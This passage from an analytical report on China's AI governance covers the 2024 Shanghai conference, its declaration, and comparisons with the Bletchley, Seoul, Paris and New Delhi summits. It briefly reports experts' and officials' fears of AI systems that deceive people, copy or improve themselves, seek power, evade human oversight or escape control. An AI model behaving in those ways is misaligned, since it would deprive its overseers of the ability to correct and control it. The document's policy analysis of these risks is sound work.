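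The fullest discussion of severe risks took place the next day at a forum organised by Concordia AI, which also wrote the main account of it (Concordia AI, 2024). Concordia AI chose speakers who take these risks seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts as a whole think.

They did largely agree on the technical questions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, presented the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of the Bletchley summit. He stressed how poorly current methods reduce the risks and called for risk thresholds, early warning and systems that are safe by design. In a panel on research, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and three Chinese scientists concluded that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was most worried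 about systems that copy and improve themselves, while Song was most worried about agents that start to seek power as a means to another goal.

They differed over how much effort safety deserves. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested 10 percent of AI research and development, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong suggested a third. Wang Yingchun of Zhou's laboratory wanted safety and capability to progress at about the same rate, which is a target for results rather than budgets.

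They also disagreed about regulation. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, criticised approaches that sort AI systems by risk. Zhang said that China was instead pursuing a "value-based" strategy that separates immediate dangers from uncertain future ones, and called the country a "leading follower" whose rules must still help the industry grow. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, warned that people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop and that rules must anticipate future systems.

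The most practical disagreement concerned the order of international steps:

- Cass-Beggs proposed a framework convention, in which states first agree on principles and then negotiate protocols on particular problems. At the Tsinghua forum the day before, he had also called for binding agreements through the United Nations.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to create a central AI office, similar to the European Union's.
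- Robert Trager of Oxford University favoured international safety standards with a reporting system to encourage compliance, but thought that many matters could stay with national governments.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued for "safety in parallel". Chinese and American experts would compare practices while each country made its own systems safer, and a high-level agreement could come later.

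Sheehan's proposal required the least from governments that distrust each other, so it was the easiest to start. Its weakness is that neither side can be sure what the other is doing. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute on AI governance, took a position between these. He wanted more exchange between technical experts, more spending on safety research and flexible regulation. He also said China wished to be included in global discussions and would include others in its own.

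### Did the experts influence the official texts?

The 5 July forum cannot have shaped Li's speech or the Shanghai Declaration, because both came out the day before. Officials may have heard the same arguments earlier, but the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) refers broadly to "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" and includes neither a spending share nor Yao's demand for proof.

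Two weeks later the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The party prepares such decisions over months, so the call probably arose from the same concern as the conference rather than from the conference itself.

The 2025 conference offers better evidence of influence. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan included proposals for more research spending on interpretability and safety, and for shared platforms so that countries could recognise each other's safety tests. Speakers at the 2024 forum had made similar requests. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission also praised Zhou's 45-degree rule at the first WAIC plenary on safety. But the plan was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and Concordia AI found no public body responsible for carrying it out.

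The China AI Safety and Development Association hosted that plenary. It is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority at home was still innovation and economic growth. If so, experts such as Yao and Xue are useful to Beijing abroad even when their advice has little effect on domestic rules. Xi's 2026 speech put more weight on risk, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether this would speed up safety research or simply tighten control of the industry.

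## The Shanghai Declaration and the AI safety summits

Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the opening ceremony on 4 July 2024. Its five parts cover AI development, safety, the governance system, public participation and social well-being. The part on development comes first and is the longest, with seven paragraphs compared with five on safety and three on governance.

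### What the declaration contains

Much of the development part expands on Li's first two proposals. The English text from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office includes promises to set up platforms for technology transfer, distribute AI infrastructure fairly and "avoid technical barriers". That last phrase is ambiguous. In trade law, technical barriers are product standards and testing rules that keep out foreign goods, but Chinese officials often use similar language about export controls. The declaration contains no definition of the phrase, so a government could endorse it and keep all its restrictions.

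The same part upholds every country's right to independent development. It says each government should write AI laws to suit its own conditions, and foreign suppliers should obey those laws and respect the country's social system, religion and culture. American companies in China would therefore have to accept Chinese controls on content, and Chinese companies selling abroad would have the same obligations to the countries they sell in. Suppliers should also observe "applicable international law", but the text doesn't explain what they should do when it conflicts with local law.

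On safety, the declaration encourages countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to review the ethics of research. It does not define the levels or identify any danger serious enough to stop a company from releasing a model. The phrase "human decision-making and supervision" appears once, in a sentence about using AI tools to prevent AI risks. The condition therefore applies only to automated safety measures and is much narrower than the Global AI Governance Initiative's principle that people should always control AI.

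The declaration lists dangers mostly familiar from internet policy: privacy violations, hacking, malicious software, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. Under the declaration, governments would "jointly combat" the manipulation of public opinion, within domestic and international law. Such cooperation would be difficult because what Chinese regulators treat as harmful information may be ordinary political speech elsewhere.

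The declaration is somewhat clearer than the readout of Li's speech about where countries should govern AI together. It supports a larger voice for developing countries and the United Nations as the "main channel", which still leaves room for other channels, such as WAICO. The final two parts are less contentious and cover public consultation and AI education, and the use of AI in health care, care for the elderly and environmental protection.

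### A declaration without signatories

The declaration is worded as an agreement, with phrases such as "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", but the published text does not identify who "we" refers to or name any signatories.

Accounts from the time differ on who was responsible for the Shanghai Declaration. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the conference had issued it. Xinhua treated it as a statement by China, and Zhu said it represented "China's stance". Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, a report for the financial news service Yicai, attributed it to the city. These descriptions are compatible if Chinese officials drafted the text and the city's leader released it in the conference's name.

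The declaration's closing paragraph is the best evidence that other governments had not adopted it. In that paragraph, the unnamed "we" look forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry. Chen made the same appeal on stage, according to China Daily. Governments that had already agreed to the text would not need to be asked for a response. Visiting officials may have seen a draft, but no public record shows that the countries at the ministerial roundtable negotiated or approved one. The declaration is therefore a conference statement of Chinese policy, not an international agreement.

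Chinese leaders have since given the Shanghai Declaration little prominence. In his keynote at the 2026 conference, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) listed China's contributions to AI governance since 2023. He included the UN resolution on capacity building and WAICO, but neither the declaration nor the action plan that the conference issued in 2025.

### Comparison with Bletchley and Seoul

The first two AI safety summits produced texts backed by named governments. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. The list is of "countries represented", but the UK government (2023) announced the text as an agreement between them.

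South Korea and Britain held the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, six weeks before Li's speech. Ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and an EU representative adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Chinese officials did attend in person and join the day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

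| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | Shanghai Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 22 May 2024 | 4 July 2024 |
| Adopted by | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No named governments |
| Main risks named | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control of frontier models | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Data theft, hacking, disinformation, terrorism and crime |
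| Preferred forum | Existing international bodies and further summits | AI safety institutes and further summits | The UN as "main channel" |
| Weight given to development | One paragraph on developing countries | Part of "inclusivity", one of three themes | The longest part |

The texts differ most on severe risks. At Bletchley, governments warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or accidental, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The Seoul ministers were more specific, describing models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

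None of this is in the Shanghai Declaration, although China had endorsed the Bletchley warning eight months earlier. The organisers almost certainly knew about the subject. On the day they released the declaration, experts at the conference were discussing how to govern frontier AI, and Wenhui Daily (2024) introduced its report on their forum with a call for international cooperation against "extreme risks". Officials have not publicly explained the omission. They may have wanted a text that would appeal broadly to developing countries, or the omission may reflect Chinese regulators' greater concern with information security.

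The declaration also does not mention human rights, which both summit texts do. China's UN resolution of 1 July called for respect for human rights, so the omission did not reflect a fixed Chinese position.

The texts are fairly close on national discretion, despite their sponsors' rivalry. The Bletchley governments accepted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances", a phrase similar to "national conditions" in the Shanghai Declaration. All three texts support testing AI and helping developing countries.

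### China and the network of safety institutes

China's place in the summits was limited from the start. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed safety testing with leading AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said it might not be "appropriate" for China to join sessions where "like-minded countries" were working together. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) quoted Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, accusing those countries of forming a "small circle" against China. Another Chinese scholar praised the Bletchley Declaration in the same article.

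The same ten countries and the EU met in Seoul on 21 May 2024 and endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding text of an international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes are government-backed bodies that study and often test advanced AI.

*Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), a commentary by two Chinese academics, objected to China's absence from the network. It said that China was deliberately keeping its distance from Western-led efforts to set norms, but also that China "must not be excluded" from setting them. These two explanations do not fit together well. The membership lists and Dowden's remark make exclusion the more likely explanation, though there is no public record of China asking to join and being refused.

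Chinese industry was less isolated. Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer, was among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at Seoul.

Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the institutes, launched it in February 2025 alongside the next summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it did not appear set up to test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, although some of its members did such work. They saw the launch as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers. They also argued that senior Chinese experts' presence at Bletchley had made AI safety a more legitimate policy subject in China. If so, the summits influenced Chinese policy even though parts of them were closed to China.

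### How people have read the declaration

Published accounts from July 2024 offer little direct support for the view, common among commentators, that Shanghai was China's answer to the safety summits. The foreign ministry's readout does not mention the summits. Ma Zhaoxu's attack on exclusive alliances might have been aimed at the institutes' network, but Xinhua's account does not name the network. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua governance scholar, told Xinmin Evening News (2024) that governments needed stronger multilateral dialogue on AI safety and should work together to break down barriers, but he did not contrast Shanghai with Bletchley.

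China had already made the case for Li's proposals at the Bletchley summit. The vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called there for an "international mechanism with universal participation" and a governance framework with broad consensus, Global Times reported. Li used almost the same words in Shanghai, at a conference where China controlled the agenda.

Explicit comparisons came later. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, an article from September 2024, Cai (2024) judged China's position "largely consistent" with the Bletchley Declaration, especially in its support for international cooperation. That is true but doesn't show much, since nearly every diplomatic text on AI supports cooperation. Cai, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, acknowledged differences, including China's emphasis on each country's own development path. Cai also praised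 the Shanghai Declaration for not limiting cooperation to "membership", though it is open to everyone partly because it didn't create anything to join.

Two months later, Li and Li drew a sharper contrast between Western-led coalitions and the declaration's support for the UN and developing countries. Their account of the preferred forums is fair, but it leaves out the gap on catastrophic risk.

Another Chinese defence, made by Xiao (2026) in *China's vision for global AI governance*, is that uses of AI in health, farming and education are often more immediate concerns for poorer countries than the governance of frontier models. This helps explain the declaration's priorities, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out severe risks, because an AI-assisted cyberattack or disease outbreak could harm countries that have no frontier models and few means of defending themselves.

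Critics see the appeal to developing countries as a way of advancing China's interests. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary from an Australian security think tank, called China's efforts "largely self-serving". It argued that China wants to catch up using foreign technology and to write rules that reflect its illiberal values. The commentary is about the 2026 conference, but its argument also fits the 2024 declaration, because China would benefit from the clauses on technology transfer and technical barriers.

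The clauses that serve China's interests may also benefit others, since many developing countries want cheaper technology and a larger say too. The declaration's instruction that suppliers follow local law makes it harder to prove the charge that China is exporting its values. The omission of human rights is somewhat better evidence for that charge. The declaration achieved little by itself as an attempt to write rules because it contains none that anyone could enforce.

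### From Paris to the 2026 keynote

The summit series soon moved closer to China's priorities. France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, public benefit and access. China signed the closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States declined, as did Britain, which had started the series. Signing was easy for China because the statement was non-binding and its aims included narrowing digital divides.

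Meanwhile, the Shanghai texts became more specific about safety. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which the conference issued that July, has 13 points. Besides the proposals on research and shared testing platforms, it calls for countries to exchange information on threats and prepare emergency responses. It also includes safety guidelines for open-source communities and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It is firmer on trade than the 2024 declaration, with a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The UN remains the "main channel". The plan has no risk thresholds like those the Seoul ministers wanted, and it does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

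Two other documents from the 2025 conference week went further in some respects, according to Concordia AI. Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus", which is easy to confuse with the 2024 declaration. The Consensus warned that advanced systems might deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines that others could verify. The number of Chinese companies backing a set of voluntary safety commitments rose from 17 to 22. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks.

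The latest summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. China had attended the previous three, and India formally invited it to this one, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. Tsinghua's institute on AI governance reported that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session and presented the Global AI Governance Initiative (I-AIIG, 2026). Chen held the same rank as Wu had at Bletchley. But one participant called the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, which noted that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. Both accounts could be true if China sent a small official delegation.

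China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave a total of 91. Such wide support required a less substantive text. The text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) mostly takes note of voluntary projects on skills, access and energy. It refers to security and trust but does not use the word "safety" or mention human rights or catastrophic risk.

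Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It wants to emphasise participation by all countries, including developing ones, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That aim is consistent with the Shanghai Declaration.

Xi gave safety more prominence when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. It was the second of his four main points, after innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and later spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She cautioned that it did not show that Chinese leaders shared the international safety community's concerns about alignment.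 In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. She argued that as these models approached the frontier, China needed to address shared fears about AI to be credible as a leader.

Xi's complaint about American restrictions was more familiar. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Fortune (2026) reported the second remark as a call for no single nation to dominate AI, a reasonable reading but stronger than his words. The Strategist called his national security complaint brazen, given China's own use of security arguments to control data, trade and rare earths.

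The conference also changed the form of its closing document to a chair's statement. This is normally the host's summary of a meeting, so it is less likely than the 2024 declaration to be mistaken for an agreement among the participants. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (full text published by Jiemian, 2026) calls on leading AI companies to develop frontier models prudently and equip them with guardrails, citing threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It also calls for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to have clear limits on their authority and a record of their actions.

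This is more specific about frontier models than anything in the 2024 Shanghai text or the New Delhi declaration. It is still less precise than the Seoul statement of May 2024, and does not mention biological weapons or thresholds for severe risk.
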